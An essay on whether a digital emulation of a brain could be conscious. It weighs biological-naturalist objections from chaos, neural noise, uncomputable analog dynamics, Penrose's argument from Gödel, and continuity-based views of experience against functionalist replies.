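Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things and not on computation alone, so that ordinary computer chips will never produce it. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), is one of its best-known recent defences.

Biological naturalists have used chaos to argue for their view, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) sets out this argument before replying to it. A neuron can spike at any moment, and its voltage can take any value in a continuous range. A digital computer has to round such values, so it can't reproduce the exact path of a chaotic brain and may arrive at a very different outcome.

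The mathematics is right, since extra digits only delay the divergence. But the objection works only if consciousness requires the exact path, or something that only the exact path provides. Klatzmann and Doerig grant, for the sake of argument, that brains can do things computers can't, but ask what evidence shows that consciousness depends on those things. They think biological naturalists have yet to provide it.

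### An error smaller than the noise

In a footnote to their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that no model of a chaotic system can meet their strict definition. They cite work showing that even three connected neurons can become chaotic, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaos.

They add that the brain is noisy and that meaningful brain states develop in spite of the noise, so they offer the softer definition, which only requires errors smaller than the noise. Under this definition, two emulations of one person could behave differently from each other and from the person, as long as each did something the person might have done with the same noise.

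The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar position in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. A discrete program can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone likes. Chaos can amplify the remaining difference, but Chalmers finds it implausible that thinking depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity in the brain, because background noise would swamp such small differences. In rat cortex, the unexplained variation that London and colleagues calculated is more than twenty billion times larger than the tenth decimal place of a millivolt. Chalmers accepts that a simulation may not do exactly what the person would have done on a given occasion, but it will do something the person might have done with slightly different noise. He thinks a defender of artificial intelligence need claim no more.

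This leaves open why a good approximation would be conscious at all. Chalmers argues for that separately, with a thought experiment he calls "dancing qualia". Surgeons install a silicon copy of one brain circuit beside the original, with a switch between them, and the copy responds to every input exactly as the neurons do. If silicon produced a different experience, say blue instead of red, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience each time. But the person could never notice, because the rest of the brain would carry on as before. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience depends on the pattern of causes and effects, whatever the material.

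A chip that rounds its numbers doesn't respond exactly as the neurons do, so switching between them would change what the rest of the brain did next. A weaker version of the argument still works if the neurons' own noise causes the same kind of changes, because the person couldn't then tell the effect of the switch from ordinary variation in their thoughts. Changes of the same size wouldn't be enough, since a chip that delayed every spike slightly might have a consistent effect that the person could notice.

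### Restarting a brain

The reply to the objection from chaos is easiest to assess in steps:

1. Suppose that someone could return a living brain to an earlier state and let it run again with the same sensory input. Its ion channels and synapses would behave differently by chance, so it would leave its first path within a fraction of a second.
2. The person would be conscious both times.
3. Consciousness therefore doesn't require one exact path.
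4. An emulation that leaves the original's path because of small numerical errors has done what the brain itself would do on a second run. Leaving the path is not, by itself, a reason to think that the emulation isn't conscious.

The evidence for divergence comes from simulations such as Nolte and colleagues' model of rat cortex. But the argument doesn't depend much on noise. Even if brains turned out to be deterministic, a few extra photons entering the eye would put a chaotic brain on a different path, and nobody thinks this would make the person unconscious.

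It is also hard to deny that both runs would be conscious. If consciousness required one exact path, people would lose it whenever a synapse failed by chance, which happens all the time.

A biological naturalist could answer that no path is special, but that a brain always follows its own laws exactly, while a computer follows them only approximately. Mathematicians have proved that, for some chaotic systems, a computed path with a small error at every step stays close to an exact path that starts from a slightly different state. This result, called shadowing, partly answers the objection, but the proofs cover idealised systems and may not apply to networks with thresholds and resets.

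If noise in the brain can push a voltage up or down by any small amount, a small numerical error has the same effect as a slightly different random push, so the brain could have followed the emulation's path exactly. Someone could still insist that consciousness requires the underlying change to be continuous. No resemblance between paths could answer that objection, because it is about continuity itself.

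However, "could have followed" is a weak standard, because with enough bad luck a noisy brain could do almost anything, including drift into a seizure. Exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee a typical path either. A computer running the doubling map from the section on rounding calculates every step without error, so its path to zero is a true path of the system, but a starting value chosen at random would almost never follow it. The roadmap's softer definition should therefore require a path that is typical of the brain, not just possible.

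### Weather forecasts and climate

Klatzmann and Doerig use weather to explain why a diverging path can still be typical. A chaotic system stays on an attractor, a set of states to which its dynamics confine it, and two paths that separate can visit the same parts of the attractor about equally often. A computer can estimate how many wet days a typical year has, even though it can't forecast the rain on a particular day next year. It can also reproduce a hurricane's size, speed and eye. Klatzmann and Doerig argue only that discrete computers can capture important features of a continuous, chaotic system, so they set aside whether a simulated hurricane is "wet" in any sense.

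They also describe what a biological naturalist would have to show. The naturalist might claim that a system is conscious when it is at the right place on its chaotic attractor and unconscious when it is at the wrong place. Researchers could test this by checking where people's brain activity was on the attractor when they lost consciousness. The naturalist would also have to explain why awake people stay conscious even though their brain activity constantly moves around the attractor. If the naturalist replied that every place a waking brain visits is a right one, an emulation that visited the same places would meet the condition too.

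A computer can get long-run statistics right, as in this example, but it can also get them wrong by several percent, as with the Bernoulli map. Klatzmann and Doerig claim only that discrete computers "may still be able to capture what matters for consciousness". The makers of a particular emulation have to check whether it does.

### A recording keeps the path and loses the responses

A recording of brain activity matches the brain's path perfectly but doesn't respond to anything. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated this with five cortical neurons and two input nodes. A green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light switched on only one node and made only one neuron fire.

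They recorded every neuron's voltage during the green light and then played the recording back into the same neurons. They considered two ways of doing this. In feedforward replay, the device overwrites the neurons' voltages regardless of what the neurons are doing, so the neurons no longer influence each other. In feedback replay, the device works like a voltage clamp, a laboratory instrument that measures a cell's voltage and injects just enough current to keep it at a chosen value. The clamp supplied the missing input when there was no light, and the part that the second node would have provided when the light was red.

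When they showed the green light again, the clamp injected nothing, because the neurons' activity already matched the recording. The neurons drove each other exactly as before. The only difference was that the clamp would have forced the green response if the light had been a different color.

Gidon and colleagues use this case to argue against computational functionalism. A computation includes rules for inputs that never arrive, and the clamp makes those rules ineffective. If consciousness depends on the computation, then switching on a device that leaves the brain's activity unchanged could change or end consciousness, which they regard as paradoxical.

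Functionalists can accept the result and hold that the capacity to respond differently is part of what makes a system conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) comes close to this position. It denies that a movie of a brain is conscious and holds that consciousness depends partly on how a system would respond to interventions. Alternatively, functionalists can hold that the influence neurons actually have on each other is enough for consciousness. The clamped neurons would then keep whatever consciousness they had during the green light, and only the overwritten ones would lose it.

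An emulation qualifies on either answer, because its neurons affect each other and would respond differently to a different light. This is true even if a fixed random seed makes it repeat itself exactly whenever it receives the same input. It would still differ from a recording of the response to green, which would show that response whatever light came on.

The replay is also awkward for the view that following the exact path makes a brain conscious, because overwritten neurons follow that path as closely as the equipment allows. In an earlier thought experiment, Gidon and colleagues extended this idea until it implied that disconnected, scattered neurons might have an experience, which they treated as a reduction to absurdity.

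### When errors below the noise add up

As the example of synapses rounded down showed, the noise-level test can miss an error that always points in the same direction. Such errors also accumulate faster than noise does. Suppose that at each step, noise changes some quantity by a random amount with standard deviation σ, while a numerical error adds a fixed amount b. After n steps, the typical size of the two effects is

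noise: σ√n

error: nb

The error exceeds the noise when n is greater than (σ/b)². If b is a hundredth of σ, that happens after 10,000 steps, or one simulated second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A synapse's strength would behave like this if nothing pulled it back towards a set value.

Voltages are less vulnerable because they leak. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, each step removes a two-hundredth of any deviation from the average. The scatter from noise then levels off at about 10σ. The error, which is a hundredth of the noise at each step, levels off at 200b, or 2σ. In one neuron, this shift is only a fifth of the scatter and would be hard to notice. But if 10,000 neurons have independent noise, the scatter in their average voltage is only 0.1σ, while the shift is still 2σ, which is twenty times larger.

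Such a shift would change how often the simple threshold neuron from the section on noise fires. If its average input is two standard deviations below the threshold, it has a 2.3% chance of firing. Moving the average up by a fifth of a standard deviation raises this to 3.6%, so the neuron fires over 50% more often.

Connections between neurons can enlarge the effect. If each spike causes m further spikes on average, and m is below 1, then one spike leads to a total of

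1/(1 − m)

spikes, including itself. The total is 50 if m is 0.98 and 100 if m is 0.99. A change of about 1% in the strength of the connections can therefore double the response. At an m of 1 or more, activity keeps growing until something else limits it, and the network may enter a different regime.

Real brains have ways to resist this. For example, neurons that fire too much for a long time tend to weaken their excitatory synapses, and a correct emulation would do the same. People also tolerate some biases that are large compared with typical numerical errors. Many ion channels open and close about three times as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature, so a 1°C fever speeds them up by about 12% throughout the brain. Most people with a slight fever remain conscious.

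Anaesthetics such as propofol can make a patient unconscious without needing to damage neurons or alter their wiring. They prolong inhibitory signals at synapses across the brain. A numerical error that consistently lengthened inhibitory signals could in principle make an emulation unconscious too. The error would have to be far larger than a well-chosen time step produces, but the danger would depend on its direction as well as its size.

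### The edge of chaos in waking, anaesthesia and seizures

To tell whether a bias has gone too far, we would need to know which regimes support consciousness. Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, tested one proposal, that the slow electrical waves of a conscious cortex stay near the edge of chaos. At this edge the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, and it separates periodic activity, in which small disturbances fade, from chaotic activity. A network near this edge isn't necessarily near the criticality that Ribeiro and colleagues described in mice, which is a different border.

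They used an existing model of the cortex that tracks the average activity of patches of tissue instead of single neurons. They ran ten-second simulations of waking, anaesthesia and generalised seizures, along with 773 other settings of the model. For each, they estimated the Lyapunov exponent with the noise switched off. With the noise on, they measured Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for repetitive signals and high for varied ones. Complexity peaked near the edge of chaos. Simulated waking was slightly on the chaotic side, anaesthesia was much deeper in chaos, and seizures were periodic.

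Nobody can calculate a living brain's Lyapunov exponent this way, so they turned to a statistical test that gives a recording a score K, close to 0 for periodic signals and close to 1 for chaotic ones. In the model, K tracked the true exponent well, with a correlation of 0.84. They applied it to waves slower than about 3 cycles a second, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain or with magnetic sensors outside the head. They then compared each altered state with waking, or with a placebo for LSD:

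| State | Subjects | Chaos (K) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia with propofol, with or without sevoflurane | 2 macaques, 3 people | Higher | Lower |
| Generalised seizure | 3 people | Lower | Lower |
| LSD | 16 people | Slightly lower | Higher |

The LSD result supports the idea that waking is weakly chaotic, since a drug that moved the cortex back towards the border between order and chaos would reduce chaos and raise complexity. People whose chaos score fell more reported a more intense experience (correlation 0.55).

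Toker and colleagues also built a score for closeness to the border and compared conscious with unconscious recordings in 12 subjects, including four patients recovering from brain injuries. The score was higher during consciousness (P = 0.016 after correction for multiple tests), and it rose in all four patients as they recovered. But they had tried 19 versions of the score, and only this one remained significant after the correction. Scores from conscious and unconscious states overlapped, and they couldn't rule out that painkillers and anaesthetics had affected the patients' results.

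The direction of the anaesthesia result is also open to dispute. An earlier study of macaques under propofol, which used two of the same recordings, found that cortical activity became more stable. Toker and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study defined stability and to its assumption that the signals were linear. They acknowledge that K is sensitive to how researchers process the data, and that it is far from settled which side of the border waking activity lies on.

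If they are right, an emulation whose slow waves had become strongly chaotic or periodic would probably not be conscious in the way the original person was. Checking average firing rates might miss the problem, as Engelken and colleagues showed with their networks. The emulation's makers could check for it directly by adding one spike to a second run, as Izhikevich and Edelman did, and measuring how fast the two runs separate. They could also calculate K for the simulated brain waves and compare it with K for the person's waking recordings.

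The results also slightly weaken the objection from chaos. The anaesthetised cortex seemed to be too chaotic, whereas we might expect more chaos to bring more consciousness if consciousness depended on the brain's sensitivity to tiny differences. But this evidence concerns slow waves over large areas, and the voltages of individual neurons may behave differently.

### Where the model can stop

The errors discussed so far come from calculating the right parts imprecisely. A modeller also has to choose which parts to leave out. Treating the omitted parts as noise works only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that a model can describe its larger-scale activity without tracking the smaller scale.

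Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several scales at which the brain might have a cut-off, below which an emulation could ignore the details. A simple rule for a synapse's effect on signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could track small columns of cortex instead of single neurons. Computers clearly have such a cut-off, since one computer can emulate another by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains had no such cut-off at any scale.

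Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain probably has no usable cut-off, meaning a level below which a simulation can ignore the details. He disputes the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could run a conscious simulation of a brain at normal speed. Such a simulation would need a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, contains everything that determines experience, and is causally closed, meaning that the present state, as described, predicts the next one without lower-level details.

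Part of his argument is about evolution. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain only has to run one mind. Keeping them separate also uses more energy. McLean says neuromorphic chips, which blur the separation, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. And natural selection reuses whatever is already there, until every part depends on many others.

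McLean's main biological example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, support cells that can influence neurons. Outside cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits neurons and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change how a neuron responds in less than a second. A model that includes ATP then has to include whatever affects ATP, and McLean doubts that the list ends before the simulation becomes too large to run.

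McLean's argument raises a doubt about computing power more than about whether simulated brains could be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates three claims: that the brain's dynamics are computable in principle, that a buildable computer could simulate them, and that the simulation would preserve the organisation on which mental states depend. McLean's argument is directed at the second claim.

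A commenter on the post replied that the evidence shows only that ATP has some effect. Leaving it out might change some spikes, or even remove a source of error, but the brain's redundancy could keep its overall function the same. To refute simpler models, McLean would need a mechanism that plays a major part in the brain's computation. McLean conceded that causal closure comes in degrees and cannot be perfect, but maintained that the brain has less of it than people expect.

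An emulation can work without following the brain's exact path, provided that its description of the brain gives the right probabilities for what happens next. The details it omits can then count as noise, as long as they vary independently of what the neurons are doing. Requiring the description to predict the exact next state would mean requiring the exact path, and no description of a chaotic system, including a weather model, can follow that for long if it leaves anything out.

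ATP doesn't vary independently, because busy neurons use more of it and adenosine builds up over a day awake. Treating it as random would bias the simulation, just as giving a synapse a fixed failure rate does when the real rate depends on recent activity. But the model may need only ATP's concentration. Storing 100 concentrations for each of 86 billion neurons, at 32 bits each, would take about 34 terabytes, less than a tenth of the 400 terabytes needed to store one strength per synapse. Storing 100 for each of 100 trillion synapses would take about 40,000 terabytes. How much McLean's argument matters in practice therefore depends on how locally such chemicals have to be tracked.

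Neuroscientists could investigate this by simulating a small piece of cortex in two ways, first with detailed chemistry and then with average concentrations in its place. They could compare firing rates, synchrony and the growth of small disturbances. Any difference that remained after averaging over many runs would show that the simpler model had left out something other than noise.

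## Could brains compute something that no digital approximation can?

The differences between brain and emulation discussed so far are errors that a modeller can shrink and noise that a modeller can imitate. Some philosophers and scientists suspect that brains also do something that no computer program can do. If they are right, shorter time steps and more digits would not help.

### What no program can compute

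In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. A function is Turing-computable if some such machine, given any input, stops with the right output. Alonzo Church proposed a different definition the same year, and Turing proved that the two cover the same functions. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that such agreements between definitions led to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that every function a step-by-step method can calculate is Turing-computable.

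Turing also found a problem that no program can solve. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

This limit applies only to infinite sets of questions. For any ten programs, the correct answers are a list of ten yeses and noes, and some program prints that list, even if nobody knows which one. A human life involves finitely many stimuli and responses at any finite resolution, so a computer could always reproduce a person's behaviour in this weak sense.

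A real number is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy, as programs can for π. Most real numbers are uncomputable, because there are far more real numbers than programs. If a synapse's strength can take any value in a continuous range, its strength is probably uncomputable, and a continuous system might be able to use that value.

### A weight with infinitely many digits

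Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, showed what such a system could do in theory. Their networks have a fixed number of units, and at each step unit i takes the value

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ)

The x's are the units' current values, the u's are inputs, and the a's, b's and c's are fixed weights. The function σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves other values unchanged. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and eventually outputs yes or no.

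If every weight is a fraction, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. But a network with one irrational weight, chosen to suit the question, can answer any yes-or-no question about strings, including whether a given program stops, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

A small example shows where the extra power comes from. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then write down a decimal w whose nth digit is 7 if program n eventually stops and 3 if it runs forever. If the first four programs run forever, stop, stop and run forever, w begins 0.3773. Set x equal to w and repeat two operations, which a few units can carry out:

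d = σ(10x − 4.5)

x(next) = 10x − 4d − 3

The first operation sets d to 1 if the leading digit of x is 7 and to 0 if it is 3. The second removes that digit from x and moves the rest one place to the left. Starting from x = 0.3773, the first round gives d = 0 and x = 0.773, and the second gives d = 1 and x = 0.73. After n rounds, the network has the answer for program n.

The network never has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers, because the digits 3 and 7 are far apart. Siegelmann and Sontag used the same method in base 9, with only even digits. Their weight stores a logic circuit for every input length, and a network of roughly 1,000 units finds the right circuit and runs it.

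These networks determine whether a program stops by looking up an answer that the weight already contains, and nobody could set the weight correctly without first solving the problem. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, found that such a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain.

A weight that was uncomputable by accident would be much less impressive. An endless series of fair coin flips is almost certainly uncomputable, but it doesn't encode the answer to any particular question. Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved in 1956 that giving a computer random coin flips doesn't let it reliably compute any function that an ordinary computer can't.

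The extra digits also matter only in the long run. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that keeping a number of digits proportional to T is enough for a run of T steps. In the example, the first n answers need only about the first n digits of w. Siegelmann and Sontag also acknowledge that over any finite time, a physical system with rational constants would show the same qualitative behaviour.

### The argument from noise

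Each round in the example multiplies any error by ten, so an error of one millionth in w grows to a tenth after five rounds and can make the sixth answer wrong. A disturbance of one millionth to x in the first round would do the same even if w were exact.

Neurons have far fewer usable digits than this scheme needs. In a cell with a membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads, moving one singly charged ion across the membrane changes the voltage by about 1.6 billionths of a volt. Over a range of 100 millivolts, steps of that size allow about eight decimal digits. The 2.2 millivolts of unexplained variation that London and colleagues calculated for rat cortex reduce that to fewer than two.

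The philosopher Whit Schonbein made the general argument in *Cognition and the Power of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2005), which Shores (2009) summarises in a series of blog posts. If a network still works when noise scrambles the later digits of its values, it can't be relying on those digits, so a digital machine can ignore them. Schonbein rejects the simpler argument that brains can't use infinitely precise values because no finite object can represent infinitely many digits. A neuron could have an exact voltage without representing it as a number, just as a car engine produces a force without representing it as a number.

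Even if thinking needs noise, that noise still hides the later digits of a weight, so it doesn't give the brain access to an infinitely precise value. Schonbein instead argues that noise isn't essential to thinking, because we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and these explanations would fail if it were. For example, someone who wants milk and believes the shop has some will normally go to the shop. This argument is weak, because noise can help neurons detect faint signals without making people's behaviour erratic.

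Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, applies the argument to the timing of spikes. If a neuron fires r times a second and other cells can detect the time of each spike to within Δt, the most information that one spike can carry is about

log₂(e/(rΔt)) bits

If spikes can be timed to within 10 microseconds, a neuron firing 10 times a second can carry at most about 14.7 bits per spike. Each halving of that interval adds another bit, so a spike could carry unlimited information if its timing could be read exactly, but noise prevents this. Eliasmith cites measurements in which the efficiency of the neural code peaked at a resolution of 0.4 milliseconds, with about 3 bits per spike, and concludes that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of about 1 millisecond.

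Eliasmith's figures are limits on how much information spikes can carry. They don't show how accurately a program has to calculate those spikes, so they don't justify using 1-millisecond steps, which can bias firing rates.

### Two theorems about noisy networks

Maass and Orponen proved a version of the argument in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Their theorem covers systems that move in steps through a bounded range of states, with noise that makes each state a smooth distribution over possible states. The system must answer yes or no correctly with a fixed margin over chance, for example at least 60% of the time. Such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can, meaning a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, however precise the system's weights and however long it runs. The theorem applies to networks of spiking neurons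 and holds for arbitrarily small noise.

To see why, suppose that a state is a number between 0 and 1 and that noise moves it by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. If two states are 0.001 apart, the ranges they can end up in overlap by 95%, and no later processing can reliably tell them apart. If the system has to answer yes at least 60% of the time from one state and at most 40% of the time from another, the two must be at least 0.004 apart, so only about 250 such states fit between 0 and 1. The full proof is harder because the system's state is already uncertain before each step. Maass and Orponen therefore count distinguishable probability distributions instead of points, but the number is still finite.

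Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved a stricter limit for noise that follows a bell curve. Networks with such noise can't even reliably report whether a long string of inputs began with a 0. At every step, there is at least a small chance, c, that the noise sends the network to a new state regardless of its previous one, which erases any trace of the beginning. If c is 0.001, the chance that a trace has survived is too low for 60% reliability after about 1,600 steps.

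The theorem is compatible with people remembering events from decades ago. The value of c can shrink very quickly as a network grows, because noise would have to disturb many units at once to erase a memory. In a whole brain, c might be so small that the limit would never matter in a lifetime.

The theorems also don't imply that brains are weaker than computers. Every computer ever built is a finite automaton too, because it has finite memory rather than the endless tape of Turing's imaginary machine.

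Both theorems assume that the noise carries no hidden information, so they would not rule out extra computing power if apparently random events came from an uncomputable source. The theorems also treat time as a series of steps, although Maass and Orponen's version for spiking neurons allows spikes at any moment within a step. Both theorems concern only the answers a system gives, so they don't affect the view that consciousness needs analog processing regardless of what the system computes.

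### Equations with uncomputable solutions

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks contain an uncomputable number from the start, but the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found equations that produce uncomputable results from computable inputs. In 1979, they constructed an equation of the form dy/dt = F(t, y) in which F is computable but no solution is. In 1981, they found computable starting conditions for the wave equation, which describes sound and light, that lead to an uncomputable solution.

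A simplified version of the wave example uses a sound that starts on the surface of a sphere and travels inwards. The pressure at the centre when the sound arrives depends partly on how steeply the starting pressure changed from just inside the surface to just outside it. Suppose all programs are numbered and a computer runs them side by side, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program to stop. The starting pressure is the sum of a series of ripples. The nth ripple has a steepness of 2^(−a(n)) at the surface, and its height is that value divided by 2ⁿ.

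The ripples shrink so fast that a program can calculate the starting pressure to any accuracy. But their steepnesses add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it doesn't. No program can compute that number, and it determines the pressure at the centre.

The equations for neurons don't seem to meet these conditions. In the 1979 equation, F must change infinitely steeply with y at some points, which allows several solutions to start from the same point. If the steepness has a known limit, there is only one solution, and it is computable because Euler's method approaches it with an error that a program can calculate in advance. In the leaky neuron's equation, the steepness is always 1/τ, and the standard equations for ion channels are also smooth over the voltages that living cells reach.

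The wave example depends on focusing, which can turn ripples of negligible height into a large effect. Voltage spreads along a neuron's branches more like heat, which smooths out ripples. Pour-El and Richards proved that the heat equation always turns computable starting conditions into computable results. Even for waves, the solution is computable if we measure an approximation's error by its energy instead of its height at every point.

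Spike thresholds are a harder case. If a voltage rises exactly to the threshold and falls back, a program might never determine whether it reached it, because checking that two numbers are equal can require comparing infinitely many digits. But the probability of an exact tie is essentially zero, and any noise would push the peak above or below the threshold.

### Penrose's appeal to new physics

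The physicist Roger Penrose claimed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that conscious thought is uncomputable. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't consist of following rules. Because known physics seemed to offer no suitable uncomputable process, he looked for one in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics and gravity.

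The argument from Gödel has a well-known weakness. To see that the unprovable statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. If human reasoning followed a very complicated set of rules, mathematicians might be unable to identify those rules, let alone show that they are consistent. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a program that reasons as mathematicians do.

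Evidence for uncomputable physics would also be hard to get. Any finite set of measurements fits some computable law, so no experiment alone could prove that a process is uncomputable. Scientists would need a well-supported theory that implied it. If Penrose were right, though, an emulation based on today's physics should fail at some reasoning that people can do, so its behaviour might reveal the problem.

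### Knight's count of conscious states

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, argues that the brain can't be a classical digital computer because a lifetime of experience contains more information than its synapses can store. Knight estimates that specifying everything a person can sense at one moment takes about 200,000 bits, including 150,000 for touch and 25,000 for vision. At 15 distinguishable moments a second for 100 years, the total is 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits. The brain's synapses, at 4.7 bits each, can store about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, less than a third as much.

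The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It counts every hour of sleep, and it reduces the figures for vision and hearing by a factor of ten to allow for the limits of perception, but not the figure for touch. With the same reduction for touch, the total is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit in the synapses.

The more serious problem is the step that adds all the moments together. Knight points out that present experience depends on the past, as when red wine is surprising because the previous sip was white, and infers that specifying the present experience takes as many bits as specifying the whole sequence of past moments. But if a light switches between on and off at every press of a button, its state depends on every press so far, and one bit is enough to specify it. Similarly, someone surprised by the wine needs some trace of the last sip, but not a complete record of their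 life. Knight's total would be necessary only if every possible difference in a person's past made a difference to their experience now, which is implausible because people forget most of what they sense.

Even if the total were right, it wouldn't show that a computer can't emulate a brain. The 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits are about 1,200 terabytes, which a large computing cluster can hold.

### Computable but too expensive

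A computable brain might still be impossible to emulate in practice. Campero and colleagues list two separate objections to digital consciousness: it might require an ability that no Turing machine has, or it might require a computation too complex for anyone to carry out. Even extremely inefficient methods count as computation. One such method is a table listing a response to every possible moment of experience, but with Knight's 200,000 bits per moment it would need 2^200,000 rows.

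Chaos increases the computing needed for accuracy, but it doesn't make anything uncomputable. At the rate of error growth assumed earlier, following a brain's exact path for 80 years would take about 55 billion digits for each voltage. An emulation that only has to stay in the brain's normal range doesn't need this precision, but it still needs more computing to include more biological detail. For ordinary chemistry, the computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities in the model. Tracking a thousand times as many concentrations therefore takes about a thousand times as much computing, or more if the extra processes are fast and need shorter time steps.

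Quantum effects could be far harder to simulate. A complete description of n interacting two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has shown that thought depends on large groups of particles in such joint quantum states, and the warm, crowded interior of a cell would normally disrupt them very quickly. If thought did depend on them, a Turing machine could still calculate what the brain would do, given enough time and tape. No ordinary computer could do this in practice, although a quantum computer might.

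## Could consciousness depend on continuous change itself?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that a digital emulation is conscious even if its errors were unbiased and smaller than the brain's noise, and it modeled everything that affects a spike. They think experience depends on the kind of change that goes on in a living brain, and that a program moving in steps only describes this change. More precise arithmetic wouldn't resolve their objection, because it isn't about numerical accuracy.

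### Three meanings of "analog"

These critics often call the brain analog and the computer digital, but "analog" can mean three things. It can describe a process that is continuous in time, meaning that it can change at any moment rather than only at set moments. It can describe a continuous quantity, which can take any value within a range. It can also describe a kind of representation. In *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2011), the philosopher Corey Maley built on an account by David Lewis and argued that a representation is analog if its physical size rises and falls with the thing it represents.

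A car's fuel gauge shows the difference. An old gauge has a needle that moves smoothly from full to empty. A newer one may have a bar of ten lit segments, which go out one at a time. The bar changes in jumps, but on Maley's account it is still analog, because less fuel means fewer lit segments. A gauge that displays "6.5 gallons" is digital, because the physical size of the numerals doesn't change with the amount of fuel.

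Binary storage doesn't always represent a larger number with a larger physical quantity. A computer stores 7 as 0111 and 8 as 1000, so adding one changes all four digits and leaves fewer ones than before.

| System | Can change at any moment? | Can take any value? | Analog representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer | Yes | Yes, for practical purposes | Yes |
| Hourglass | Yes | No, sand comes in grains | Yes |
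| Photographs of a thermometer, one a minute | No | Yes, for practical purposes | Yes |
| Numbers in an emulation's memory | No | No | No |

A neuron's voltage can change at any moment and take almost any value, and many neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger. An emulation differs from the brain in all three ways, but the arguments against its being conscious don't all rely on the same difference.

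### Experience as a path

The most developed argument comes from Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman, in two works. Fekete and Edelman (2011), in *Towards a computational theory of experience*, set out a theory of what experience is. They applied the same approach to a digital computer that simulates neurons in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012). Together, the two works give roughly this argument:

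1. Experience is intrinsic. It can't depend on how somebody outside the system interprets it.
2. The state of a brain at one instant doesn't have enough structure of its own to be an experience.
3. An experience is therefore a path through the brain's possible states, and not a point.
4. A digital computer that simulates a neural network doesn't have a path of the right kind.
5. If machines can be conscious at all, they have to be analog, open to their surroundings and continuous in time.

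In *I am what I am*, Edelman and Fekete (2013) illustrate the first premise with a camera example from Balduzzi and Tononi. To an observer, the camera's sensor is one system that can record an enormous number of different pictures. But its million light detectors don't affect one another, so apart from any observer there are only a million separate devices with two states each, and the pictures exist only for whoever looks at them.

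The second premise contradicts a common assumption in neuroscience. Suppose three groups of cells respond to red, green and blue, and their activity at some moment is (5, 0, 0). Many theories would identify seeing red with this list of numbers. Fekete and Edelman object that this makes a present experience depend on inactive cells. They also object that the space of all such lists is the same everywhere, so it has no structure of its own.

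A functionalist can resist this by arguing that the capacity to respond differently is part of what makes a system conscious, which is also one of the replies to Gidon, Aru and Larkum's thought experiment about clamped neurons. The silent cells have that capacity, because they would have affected other cells if they had fired.

According to the third premise, a system interprets itself by calculating its own future from its past and its inputs. This takes time, so experience has to be a process. But the premise doesn't require the process to be continuous. A program that moves in steps of 0.1 milliseconds also calculates its next state from its current state and its inputs, so it still goes through a process, although in separate steps.

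The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Fekete and Edelman conclude that the match between a neural network and a computer simulating it is at best partial, and that the computer can't have some essential properties of real neurons and of experience. The match might be partial because the computer passes through states that the simulated network never does. If a program updates 1,000 neurons one after another, for example, then halfway through a step the computer's memory holds 500 new voltages and 500 old ones. The network's path appears only if we select the moments when a step is complete and ignore everything in between. If the selection is ours, the path doesn't belong to the computer, and the first premise rules it out.

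### Does the computation belong to the machine or to the observer?

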